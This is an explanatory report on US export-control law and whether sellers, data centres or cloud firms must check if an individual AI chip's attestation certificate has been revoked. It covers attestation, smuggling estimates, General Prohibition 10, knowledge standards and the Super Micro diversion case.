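# Legal duties to check whether an AI chip has been revoked before selling or using it

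## What is a revoked AI chip, and does any law require a check for one?

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a data-centre processor for training or running AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there. Each recent chip carries a unique electronic identity. If the issuer of that identity learns that a chip has gone to a thief or a smuggler, it could revoke the chip by withdrawing recognition of it. A later buyer, or a company about to install the chip, could then look up whether it had been revoked.

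As of December 2026, US law does not require sellers, buyers, data-centre owners or cloud companies to check whether an individual AI chip has been revoked. It does forbid dealing in a chip while knowing that it was exported illegally, and this prohibition is easy to mistake for a duty to check.

### Serial numbers, keys and certificates

The simplest way to identify an individual chip is by the serial number on its label, which an inspector can compare with shipping records, but labels are easy to fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes this year's US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men had already shipped the real servers to China and set up non-working replicas in their place, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. These replicas would have passed a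 check of the labels alone. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

A cryptographic identity is much harder to copy. NVIDIA, whose chips are at the centre of the US restrictions, burns a secret number called a private key into each chip during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this key is never exposed to software or the host computer. The chip can use it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a guide to one widely used chip by the security firm Edgeless Systems, explains that NVIDIA issues a certificate for each public key, which is in effect a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA device.

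A check, known as attestation, works roughly as follows. The person checking sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs a report that includes the number, which shows that the report is new. The checker's software confirms the signature, follows a chain of certificates back to NVIDIA, and queries an NVIDIA server to find out whether those certificates are still valid. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists the possible answers as good, revoked and unknown. In its worked example, the answer holds for 24 hours, so a good result from last month proves little about the chip's current status.

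Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to a chip might extract the key behind this identity, and could then presumably make another device pass as that chip. They propose recognising a chip by small physical quirks of its hardware. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests, which are weak evidence of how it would perform across hundreds of thousands of chips.

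### What revocation leaves running

Revoking certificates is an ordinary part of computer security. Palo Alto Networks' *About Revoking Certificates* defines revocation as the issuer marking a certificate as untrusted, and lists leaked keys, holders who are no longer trusted and changes of policy among the common reasons. The last two could plausibly cover a smuggled chip. But NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything the attestation software reports, includes a field for the reason for revocation and does not connect it with smuggling or export rules. Revoking a chip for diversion (moving it to a place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow) would therefore use a working security feature for a purpose that NVIDIA has not publicly given it.

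The word "revoked" is also imprecise, because it can apply to several certificates. An H100 presents a chain of five, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that the check fails if any of them is revoked. Certificates near the top of such a chain normally cover many devices. Driver software has its own certificates, which NVIDIA can revoke for reasons unrelated to the hardware. A legal duty to check for revocation would have to specify which certificate counts.

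Revocation does nothing to the chip itself. The troubleshooting guide only recommends that the user stop using the device and get a replacement. NVIDIA insists in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors contain no means of remote shutdown and never should. Attestation usually happens once, at start-up, before the owner of a sensitive workload releases secrets such as the key to an encrypted AI model. An operator with no such workload has little reason to run it. Checking services from other companies do not change this. Intel, for example, offers a version that examines the chip's evidence locally, but it still has to fetch the certificate status from NVIDIA.

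Other designs would be more effective. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a proposal called "offline licensing", under which a chip would compute only while it held a valid licence. With the revocation that exists today, a smuggled chip loses value only if people check its status and reject it, so it matters whether the law requires anyone to do this.

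### From the designer to the cloud customer

A chip can change hands many times after it leaves the factory. Avellar and Grunewald trace NVIDIA's sales channels. Some customers buy directly from NVIDIA, and others buy from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, which fit the chips into complete machines. Others buy through distributors, which rarely sell to end customers and mostly supply resellers. Only a few distributors are large, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, while the resellers are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. A revocation check could therefore be much harder to organise among resellers than among distributors.

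The company that finally installs the chips may use them itself or rent out their computing power as a cloud operator. A cloud customer never sees the label, but one running a confidential workload can have the chip attested remotely. The last buyer is not always obscure. C4ADS (2026), a research nonprofit, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify likely routes for restricted NVIDIA chips, including direct acquisition by Chinese universities and research institutions.

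The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the statute behind most US controls on civilian goods with military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under these rules, sending a chip out of the United States is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. US rules may therefore govern a Malaysian data centre's sale of its servers to another firm in Malaysia.

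Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may go ahead without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one. The regulations often require one for advanced AI chips, depending on the destination and the buyer.

### How many chips go astray

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research group at Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, but says the exact volume is unknown. The best recent estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers smuggling into China up to the end of 2025. Its central figure is 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit measures computing power, so a newer chip counts as more than one. Because chips are revoked individually, the estimated number of physical chips is more useful here. It is about 466,000, with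 a range from 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated total smuggling in two ways. It first added up the cases alleged in indictments and investigative reporting, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered that figure to account for false or failed shipments and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the volume each was likely to sell. The central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. These are reassuringly close, although both calculations use reports about the same few dealers.

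Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total: the Super Micro indictment, which concerns $2.5 billion of servers, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, while NVIDIA's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Both cases were still allegations when Epoch AI published in April, and if the missing Megaspeed chips turn out to be in a warehouse, the documented total will shrink considerably.

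The bigger unknown is how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggled computing power is detected, based partly on data about tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. An issuer can revoke only the chips it has identified. If the central estimate is right, most smuggled chips would not be marked as revoked, and a duty to check would miss them even if everyone obeyed it.

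Other evidence is consistent with this range but doesn't narrow it much. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000, but it uses part of the CNAS model, so the two estimates are not independent. Trade statistics are a more independent source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but national trade figures also disagree for ordinary reasons.

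### Checking, refusing, reporting and keeping records

US law does not impose a duty to check whether an AI chip has been revoked. Under such a duty, a reseller offered eight second-hand H100s would have to look up all eight, however respectable the dealer seemed. Skipping the look-up would be a breach even if none of the chips had been revoked.

A reseller's duty to refuse depends on what it knows, so it must stop the deal if it learns that the chips left the United States illegally. ECRA, reproduced in vLex's *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*, bars anyone without valid authorisation from buying, storing, using, selling, financing or servicing a controlled item with knowledge of a violation connected with it. BIS's regulations contain a near-identical ban, which also appears as "General Prohibition 10". BIS's *Part 764* provides for administrative and criminal sanctions.

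A reseller can turn down a suspicious deal without reporting it, which leaves the dealer free to try another buyer. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would change this for exporters. As introduced in May 2025, it would have required them to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

Exporters already have to keep records, but mainly of transactions. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general record-keeping rule does not cover inventory logs, which list the chips currently on site. BIS does require these logs, along with reports twice a year, from "Data Center Validated End Users", a class of data-centre operators with a special BIS authorisation. This is probably the closest any current US rule comes to tracking chips after delivery, but an operator can keep a complete and accurate log without looking up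 any chip's certificate.

Any of these duties can come from different legal sources, and the source determines who can enforce it. The simplest source is a direct mandate, where a statute or regulation requires an action and the government can punish anyone who does not take it.

Firms have an indirect duty to inquire because ignorance is a poor defence. BIS guidance tells them to watch for "red flags", abnormal circumstances suggesting that goods may be headed for the wrong user or destination. The guidance states that it does not change the EAR. Its force comes from the ban on knowing dealings. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a red flag triggers a duty to inquire, and that firms may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. A reseller who sees the word "revoked" on a screen and buys anyway would therefore struggle to claim ignorance. It is much less clear how the law treats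 a reseller who never checked the chip's status.

The last possible source of a duty to check is contract. A chip designer could make its customers promise to check every used chip they buy, but normally only the parties to the contract could enforce the promise, and it would not bind later buyers who had not agreed to it. The existing terms deal with other matters. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who linked large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming chips for AI training, in breach of the company's terms of service. NVIDIA also requires a commercial licence from anyone who offers its attestation software as part of a paid service, but this does not require cloud operators to run the software.

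### Where the law stands in December 2026

Congress could soon change US law, though perhaps not on this point. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed the Chip Security Act among three chip bills still under consideration for the defence bill. On 3 December, when none of these measures was yet law, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a set of chip measures that committee members want in the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

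Passing the Chip Security Act would not by itself create a duty to check whether a chip has been revoked. The House committee version of March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them to a destination of concern. That provision covers how exporters secure and monitor chips, and does not require the next buyer to look anything up.

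Some other country may already require a status check on individual AI chips, perhaps inside a wider customs or licensing rule. The lack of such a requirement in US law and US bills is not evidence either way. The United States, whose export controls create most of the demand for such a check, has not imposed one and relies on its ban on knowing dealings.

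## Who is liable today for selling or using a chip known to be diverted?

Almost anyone who handles an AI chip knowing it was diverted can be liable under US law. That includes people who had no part in the smuggling, such as a later buyer, the data centre that houses the chip or the technician who repairs it. Most people who don't know about the diversion are not liable, but someone who sends a chip to another country without a required licence commits a civil violation even if it was an honest mistake.

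### The ban on knowing dealings

General Prohibition 10, which BIS sets out in the EAR at 15 CFR 736.2(b), has three conditions. The item must be "subject to the EAR", which includes US-made goods and some foreign-made ones. Someone must have broken the export rules in connection with the item, be about to break them, or intend to. The person now dealing with the item must know this.

The ban covers trading the item (ordering, buying, selling, lending, financing), physically handling it (transporting, storing, hiding, removing, disposing of it), and using or servicing it. BIS repeats the ban in its list of punishable violations, at 15 CFR 764.2(e), and adds negotiating to bring about any of these dealings. A broker who knowingly negotiates a sale of smuggled servers could therefore be in breach even if the sale falls through.

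Neither provision requires the person to have taken part in the original violation. The problem stays with the item through later sales, which is presumably why CM Trade Law says that missing authorisation "taints" a chip. The text sets no date on which the taint ends and makes no exception for a buyer who paid a fair price. Licence exceptions, which let many exports go ahead without an individual licence, do not apply to General Prohibition 10.

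The original violation can also be minor. BIS says that people may keep dealing with goods whose only violation is an error in an electronic export filing, once they have notified the agency and corrected the filing. Without that exception, such an error could bar everyone who knew about it from dealing with the server it covered.

But General Prohibition 10 requires a violation of export law. If a thief took a server from a warehouse in Texas and sold it in Ohio, the prohibition would not apply unless someone also planned to export it illegally, though other laws deal with stolen goods. Nor would it apply to a chip whose issuer revoked it because the secret key had leaked. So a buyer who learns only that a chip is revoked, and not why, does not yet know that anyone broke the export rules.

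General Prohibition 10 mentions the revocation of licences, not of chips. A person may not rely on a licence or licence exception after receiving notice that BIS has suspended or revoked it. The bar starts with the notice, so the rule does not require anyone to check the status of a licence or exception.

BIS has used the knowledge provision against an ordinary seller. GW Thompson Law describes how Unisol ignored a warning about the control status of thermal cameras, then sold them for export to Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela without the required licences. BIS could have charged Unisol with exporting without a licence, but instead charged it with acting with knowledge of a violation. A mark against a particular chip might serve as a similar warning, but the history of one chip is harder to confirm than the legal status of a product, which is what Unisol was warned about.

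### Getting permission to deal with a tainted chip

If a data centre learns, a month after installing a server, that smugglers had supplied it, the ban, read literally, leaves the owner almost no lawful option. Running the server, storing it and getting rid of it are all violations. The ban has no grace period for someone who bought in good faith and found out later.

Under 15 CFR 764.5(g), a person who has disclosed their own violation can ask BIS for permission for dealings that the ban would otherwise forbid. Anyone else who notifies BIS of a violation can also ask, including a buyer who did nothing wrong. The request must explain when and how the violation occurred, describe the goods and their value, identify the parties, and list the activities for which the person wants permission. If BIS agrees, those future activities are no longer violations. The permission does not excuse anything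 the person has already done, and sending the chip to another country, or passing it to a new user in the same country, may need a separate authorisation.

Returning the item to the United States is simpler, because the owner only has to notify BIS. Once the item is back, its history no longer restricts what people may do with it, as long as they follow the ordinary export rules. Most buyers in Asia probably won't find this attractive, since they would lose the use of an expensive machine. The rule also sets no deadline for BIS to answer a request, and a server that sits idle for months loses value.

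BIS has once relaxed its rules for illegally exported goods, when the comprehensive US embargo on Libya ended in April 2004. It allowed later owners and repairers of equipment that had been exported to Libya illegally to deal with the less sensitive items without a licence, on condition that they reported within ninety days what they knew about how the equipment had arrived. The more sensitive items still needed a licence, and the concession excluded anyone who had been a party to the illegal export. A similar arrangement for AI chips would encourage owners to come forward, but the prospect of one would presumably also make smuggled chips more attractive to buyers.

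### What the government has to prove

What the government must prove depends on what the person did and on the punishment it seeks. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* sets the maximum penalties, and BIS's *Penalties* gives the inflation-adjusted civil figure.

| What the government must show | Example | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The violation happened | A distributor sends a controlled chip to China without a licence, believing that it needs none | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation; loss of licences and export privileges |
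| The person also knew of a violation connected with the item | A reseller buys a chip that it knows smugglers took to China | The same civil penalties |
| The person acted wilfully | Either of them goes ahead knowing that the act is illegal | A fine of $1 million, and 20 years in prison for an individual |

Liability without fault follows from the wording of the rules. General Prohibition 1, which covers sending controlled goods to listed countries, depends on what the item is and where it is going. It does not mention what the exporter knew, whereas General Prohibition 5, on forbidden users and uses, contains the word "knowingly". The statute's clause on civil penalties covers "each violation" and does not mention intent. It includes culpability only as a factor the Commerce Department may consider when setting the amount.

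This type of liability applies mainly to people who move chips across borders or pass them to a new user. Someone who merely buys, stores or runs a chip comes under General Prohibition 10, which they violate only if they act with knowledge. More shipments may soon need a licence, which would create more ways to break the law by accident. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published on 1 December 2026, reports a Commerce Department statement that advanced chips going to five more countries would require licences, with an exception for some US-headquartered companies.

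Wilfulness is harder to prove than knowledge, because in US criminal law it generally means knowing that one's conduct is unlawful. A foreign data-centre manager might know that a server had reached the country in breach of US rules, but believe that running it there was legal. That manager would have the knowledge that General Prohibition 10 requires, but a prosecutor might struggle to prove a wilful crime. A civil case also needs no jury, because the agency imposes the penalty itself after giving notice and the opportunity for a hearing.

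The statute sets the fixed civil maximum at $300,000. BIS adjusts it every year for inflation, and the $374,474 figure dates from January 2025. For a transaction worth more than about $187,000, the higher limit is twice its value, and a server with eight top-end chips can easily cost more than that threshold.

For a company that depends on American hardware, losing export privileges could hurt more than a fine. A denial order bars the company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and bars everyone else from joining it in one. BIS can also issue a temporary order of up to 180 days, without first hearing from the company, to stop a violation it considers imminent. After a criminal conviction, the denial can last ten years and extend to affiliated people and companies. A convicted person also forfeits the illegally exported goods, the proceeds, and any property used in the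 crime.

BIS can often respond to a disclosed violation with a warning letter or no action. It counts disclosure in a company's favour and a deliberate decision not to disclose against it, but a company that discloses can still be referred to prosecutors.

### Causing or helping someone else's violation

People can also be liable for violations that others commit. Under 15 CFR 764.2(b), it is unlawful to cause, aid, abet, induce, procure, permit or approve an act that the export rules prohibit. The terms "permit" and "approve" are useful in cases against managers, who seldom ship servers themselves.

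The Federal Register's *In the Matters of Trilogy International Associates, Inc* (2018) shows how BIS divides charges between a company and its president. In October 2015, the agency alleged that Trilogy had made three unlicensed exports of controlled items to Russia. It charged the company with the exports and William Michael Johnson, its president and general manager, with causing or aiding them.

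Section 764.2(b) does not mention knowledge. Words such as "abet" and "counsel" normally imply it, but "cause" does not, and a company could cause an illegal shipment by giving a freight forwarder a wrong description in good faith. The provision could therefore cover some people whom General Prohibition 10 does not. An ordinary buyer of a second-hand chip is unlikely to be one of them, because the illegal export usually took place before the buyer got involved. A buyer who places an order that the seller can fill only by smuggling is at much greater risk of liability.

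### A warning about a whole class of chips

On 13 May 2025, BIS applied General Prohibition 10 to chips that had not been smuggled. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) concerns advanced AI chips developed or produced by companies from China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. It gives three models made by the Chinese company Huawei, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, as examples.

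The agency argues that Chinese designers of such chips probably use American software or technology, and that the factories that make the chips probably use equipment derived from American technology. The chips are therefore likely to be subject to the EAR even though no American company sold them. Sending the design files to the factory would then have required a US licence, as would sending the finished chips back to the designer. Some of the companies involved may also be on the Entity List, a register of organisations that face extra licence requirements. Unless the companies had obtained the licences, there was a "high probability" that someone had broken US law before any customer used the chips.

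BIS chose that phrase deliberately, since knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. By publishing its reasoning, BIS made it much harder for a buyer to claim ignorance. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) describes the guidance as notice to all persons and companies in the United States and abroad. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) calls it the first of its kind.

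BIS also said that anyone planning to buy, use or service one of these chips without their own BIS authorisation should first confirm with the supplier that authorisation exists for both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the transfer of the finished chip back from it. This is probably the closest that US authorities have come to telling buyers to check a chip's legal history before using it. The one exception is that BIS will not take action against someone who obtains a chip solely to analyse what it can do, for example by destructive testing.

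Lawyers differ somewhat in how strongly they describe the guidance's effect. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says that BIS was effectively requiring a licence for any use of the chips. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a law-firm alert, stays closer to the agency's wording and says that use "risks violating" General Prohibition 10. The alert's description is more legally accurate, because the guidance creates a presumption and does not amend the regulations. A company with proof that the chip's makers held the necessary licences would have a good defence, and in a contested case BIS would presumably still have to prove both the violation and the company's knowledge of it. The difference matters little to a company deciding whether to buy, because few suppliers are likely to have such proof.

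The guidance affects buyers much as a revocation notice would. The chips work as before, but a public authority has announced a problem with their history, and anyone who uses them after reading the announcement takes a legal risk. The government does not need a new statute to create that risk, because General Prohibition 10 already provides the penalty.

The BIS guidance rests on an inference about how an entire product line was produced, while a revocation for diversion would record that a particular chip had been diverted. A buyer can apply the guidance by reading the model name. To learn whether one H100 among hundreds of thousands was diverted, the buyer would need its serial number or certificate and somewhere to look it up. The guidance also comes from the agency that enforces the export rules, while NVIDIA, a private company, controls the status of its certificates.

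The Huawei guidance covers every unit of the three models, so BIS does not have to detect each diversion. BIS could not issue a similar warning for every NVIDIA H100, because most of NVIDIA's chips are in lawful hands and the warning would cover many innocent owners. A comparable warning about smuggled American chips would have to identify individual units. The text of General Prohibition 10 seems to allow BIS to publish a list of serial numbers connected with known violations, and such a list would give buyers firmer grounds for knowing that a particular chip was connected with a violation than the Huawei guidance does.

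### One server and four companies

Imagine that an American manufacturer sells a server containing eight restricted chips to a distributor in Southeast Asia, for use there. The distributor sends it without a licence to a reseller in China. The reseller sells it to a Chinese cloud operator, which rents the server's computing power to a customer. All four companies know that the server should not be in China. Each sale is for $300,000.

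The distributor faces the most liability. It reexported the server without a licence, which is a civil violation regardless of what it knew. It also sold the server knowing that a violation was about to occur, which breaches General Prohibition 10. If it told the manufacturer that the server would stay in Southeast Asia, it may also have made an unlawful false statement, because the ban on misleading statements covers statements that reach the government through another person. If the distributor acted wilfully, the individuals who arranged the deal risk prison.

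The reseller ordered, bought, stored and sold a diverted chip, and General Prohibition 10 lists each of these acts. If its order prompted the illegal shipment, the reseller also helped cause the distributor's violation. Its sale to the cloud operator is an in-country transfer, and where that transfer needs a licence, the reseller is liable for selling without one, even without knowledge.

The cloud operator clearly commits a breach by buying the server, running it or keeping it in the rack. Renting it out may also count as lending the server, but BIS would hardly need that argument. Other companies that know about the diversion could also be liable, including the bank that financed the purchase, the owner of the building and the contractor that replaces a failed chip.

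Each company faces its own penalties, so one server can lead to several. If the server sells for $300,000, the civil maximum for each unlawful sale or purchase would be $600,000, twice the price. The customer might pay only a few thousand dollars to lease it. For leases of American goods, BIS's penalty guidelines, reproduced by CustomsMobile, generally use the value of the lease. Twice that would be less than the fixed maximum of $374,474, so the fixed maximum would apply.

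Whether a cloud customer is liable depends largely on the meaning of "use", which General Prohibition 10 does not define. In everyday English, a company that trains an AI model on a chip is using the chip. The prohibition is broad, and the Huawei guidance warns against use without limiting this to use by owners. But most of the other acts the prohibition lists involve controlling a physical object or making a deal to obtain it. A cloud customer never touches the server and usually cannot choose which machine runs its job. One can reasonably argue that the operator uses the chip and sells the customer a service.

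Neither the regulation nor the Huawei guidance settles whether renting a chip counts as using it, and the answer may depend on the arrangement. A customer that rents a whole server for a year and controls all the software on it looks very much like a user of the item, but the case is weaker for someone who buys an hour on a shared machine. If "use" covered everyone whose request a chip processes, a person who had read about a smuggling case and then asked a chatbot running on the smuggled servers a question could be breaking US export law. BIS is unlikely to read the word that broadly, which suggests that there is a limit, but the agency has not defined it in the text.

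A customer can also become liable without "using" anything. If it promises to rent the capacity so that the operator will buy the smuggled server, it may have induced the purchase, which 764.2(b) covers. Large customers are the most likely to do this, because operators sometimes buy hardware to fill a specific order.

If the companies do not know the chip was diverted, the distributor is still liable for the unlicensed reexport, and the reseller may be liable for its transfer within China. The cloud operator and its customer, however, would generally have committed no violation by buying, running or renting the server. A duty to check the chip's status would therefore affect them most.

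### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns people accused of organising a diversion rather than careless buying. In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced the indictment in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro who was then on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

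Prosecutors allege that the men had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to the company through Taiwan. The company then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. False records named the company as the final user. The replica servers were allegedly meant to deceive both the manufacturer's compliance staff and a US official.

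The often-quoted $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" of them went to China, but their announcement gives a firm figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went there. On that amount alone, the civil maximum of twice the transaction value would exceed $1 billion.

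Each defendant faced three conspiracy charges: conspiring to violate ECRA (up to 20 years in prison), to smuggle goods (up to five years), and to defraud the United States (up to five years). The prosecutors did not need to charge the men under General Prohibition 10 because they accuse them of planning the illegal exports. The indictment does not charge the customers in China who allegedly received the servers, although General Prohibition 10 would cover a customer who knew the servers had been exported illegally.

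AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, covering the three conspiracies and obstruction of justice. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the board. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors described him in March as a fugitive.

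Liaw's trial was due to begin in November 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the court moved it to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer said that documents the government had demanded from Super Micro might help the defence. That article is the only source for the new date. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Sun's plea does not prove them, but it makes a jury more likely to hear from someone who took part.

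Super Micro itself is not a defendant. It has dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two men, and it says an internal investigation found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. But Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* that the company has received a grand jury subpoena covering its compliance programme, as well as subpoenas and inquiries from other authorities, including BIS.

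The inquiry is not an accusation, but the managers' lack of knowledge would not necessarily end it. Licence requirements depend on the country of ultimate destination. If the servers were bound for China when they left the United States, the exports needed a licence that the manufacturer did not have. BIS could then, in principle, impose a civil penalty without proving that anyone now running the company knew. The company could cite the deception of its compliance staff to argue for a smaller penalty.

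## When does failing to check count as knowledge?

Failing to look up a chip's status probably does not count as knowledge by itself, but it can if the buyer already suspected a problem with the chip and chose not to find out more. This matters most to people who buy, house or repair chips without moving them across a border, because General Prohibition 10 applies to them only if they know of a violation.

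### The legal definition

The EAR define knowledge at 15 CFR 772.1, and BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) quotes the definition. A person knows of a circumstance if they have "positive knowledge" that it exists or is substantially certain to occur, or "an awareness of a high probability" that it exists or will occur. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded facts they knew, or wilfully avoided learning facts.

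Suppose a dealer offers a reseller in Singapore eight second-hand H100s. If the dealer admits that the chips left the United States on false papers, the reseller has positive knowledge. If the dealer admits nothing, but the invoices name an end user that the reseller knows to be fictitious, buying the chips would be conscious disregard. If the dealer offers to send the shipping file and the reseller asks him not to, that looks like wilful avoidance.

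Disregard and avoidance are evidence that the reseller realised someone had probably broken the export rules, not extra kinds of knowledge. A reseller who never considered whether anyone had broken the rules was careless but lacked that awareness.

The definition does not set a number for "high probability". NYU Compliance & Enforcement traces the phrase in the EAR to 1996. The main US law against foreign bribery has used the same test since 1988, and authorities rely on it in enforcement against companies that pay bribes through agents. Large exporters therefore have long experience with the rule that they cannot escape liability by leaving inconvenient facts to a middleman.

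In 2004, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition of knowledge and replacing the words "high probability". The agency could then have asked what a sensible reseller would have realised, whatever the actual reseller thought. But the definition BIS quoted twenty years later still has the old wording, which is good evidence that carelessness alone does not count as knowledge.

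Treasury's *§ 850.216* (2024), part of its rules on American investment abroad, goes further than the EAR. It lists "reason to know" as a separate form of knowledge, alongside awareness of a high probability. The EAR mention "reason to know" only as a variant of "knowledge" and give all the variants a single definition. A lawyer could argue that the phrase must add something in the EAR too, but the Treasury rule shows that an agency can make this explicit.

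It can also be unclear what a company knows, because a company can know something only through people. BIS charged a firm called Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge of illegal exports. In its discussion of the case, Export Law Blog points out that the definition of knowledge does not specify when a company knows something, or whether everything each employee knows counts. Under BIS's guidance, an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's. A technician who runs an attestation test and sees the word "revoked" might therefore put the whole data centre on notice, even if the purchasing department never hears about it.

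### What a red flag requires

BIS explains how to apply the standard in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its "Know Your Customer" guidance. Under this guidance, a company first looks for red flags in the information it has. If there are none, it can rely on what the customer says and has "no affirmative duty" to inquire or verify, unless the EAR expressly require it. This is the clearest official statement that the law does not require sellers to run checks on every deal.

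If a red flag appears, the company must look into it. BIS gives the example of a customer who turns down installation that the price already includes, which might mean the goods are going somewhere else. The company should ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, then reassess everything it has learned. It may go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. If they don't and it goes ahead anyway, it risks being treated as having had "knowledge". A company with remaining doubts should drop the deal, or send the facts to BIS, usually as a licence application, and wait.

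The guidance also forbids "self-blinding", which means cutting off information that reaches a company "in the normal course of business", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will go. A policy of avoiding bad news does not protect a company, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a heavier penalty. Under the guidance, firms also need procedures for passing red flags to senior staff, and lacking them could itself be a form of self-blinding.

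Most of the supplement's 29 red flags concern the customer or the route, but No. 22 concerns the item itself. It applies when a company receives an order or request related to an item that needs a licence, and "there is uncertainty about the license history for the item". BIS says that such requests include those to install, service or upgrade the item. The company must resolve the uncertainty before proceeding, or risk breaking the ban on acting with knowledge of a violation.

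A revocation for diversion would clearly be a red flag under No. 22. It is less clear whether the red flag arises when nobody has checked for a revocation. A broad reading could cover almost any used H100 that comes without export papers, since its licence history is uncertain and looking up its status would be an obvious first step. But BIS's example supports a narrower reading, because it involves information the company already has, such as that the buyer is in a country where BIS would normally refuse a licence. The narrower reading also fits better with the statement that there is no general duty to verify.

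Red flag No. 29 shows that BIS can write an affirmative duty when it wants one. It says that a company which knows that a foreign party has owners on certain restricted lists "has an affirmative duty" to work out how much they own. Even this duty begins only once the company knows about such an owner, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027.

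### The 2025 guidance on AI chips

On 13 May 2025, the same day as its warning about Huawei's chips, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It adds 11 red flags and seven recommended checks for sellers of AI chips, along with a list of best practices. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Red flags | Recommended checks and assurances |
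|---|---|---|
| The customer | It bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or bought far more afterwards; it has little online presence or inconsistent websites; its business does not need many chips; it shares an address with a restricted party, or has a similar one; it will not disclose where it or its parent has its headquarters; its address is in a country where the chips need a licence | Find out when the customer was incorporated, who owns it, and who will use the chips for what; tell it that US rules apply; obtain an end-user certificate |
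| The site | The installation address is unknown, a home, or a lawyer's, virtual or shipping office; the data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | Obtain written confirmation that the user may operate there and that the site can run the servers; visit or send an auditor; look harder at sites above 10 megawatts |
| The customer's own users | A cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Obtain an assurance that the cloud company is not providing chips for training AI models on behalf of firms headquartered in China |
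| The individual chip | None | None |

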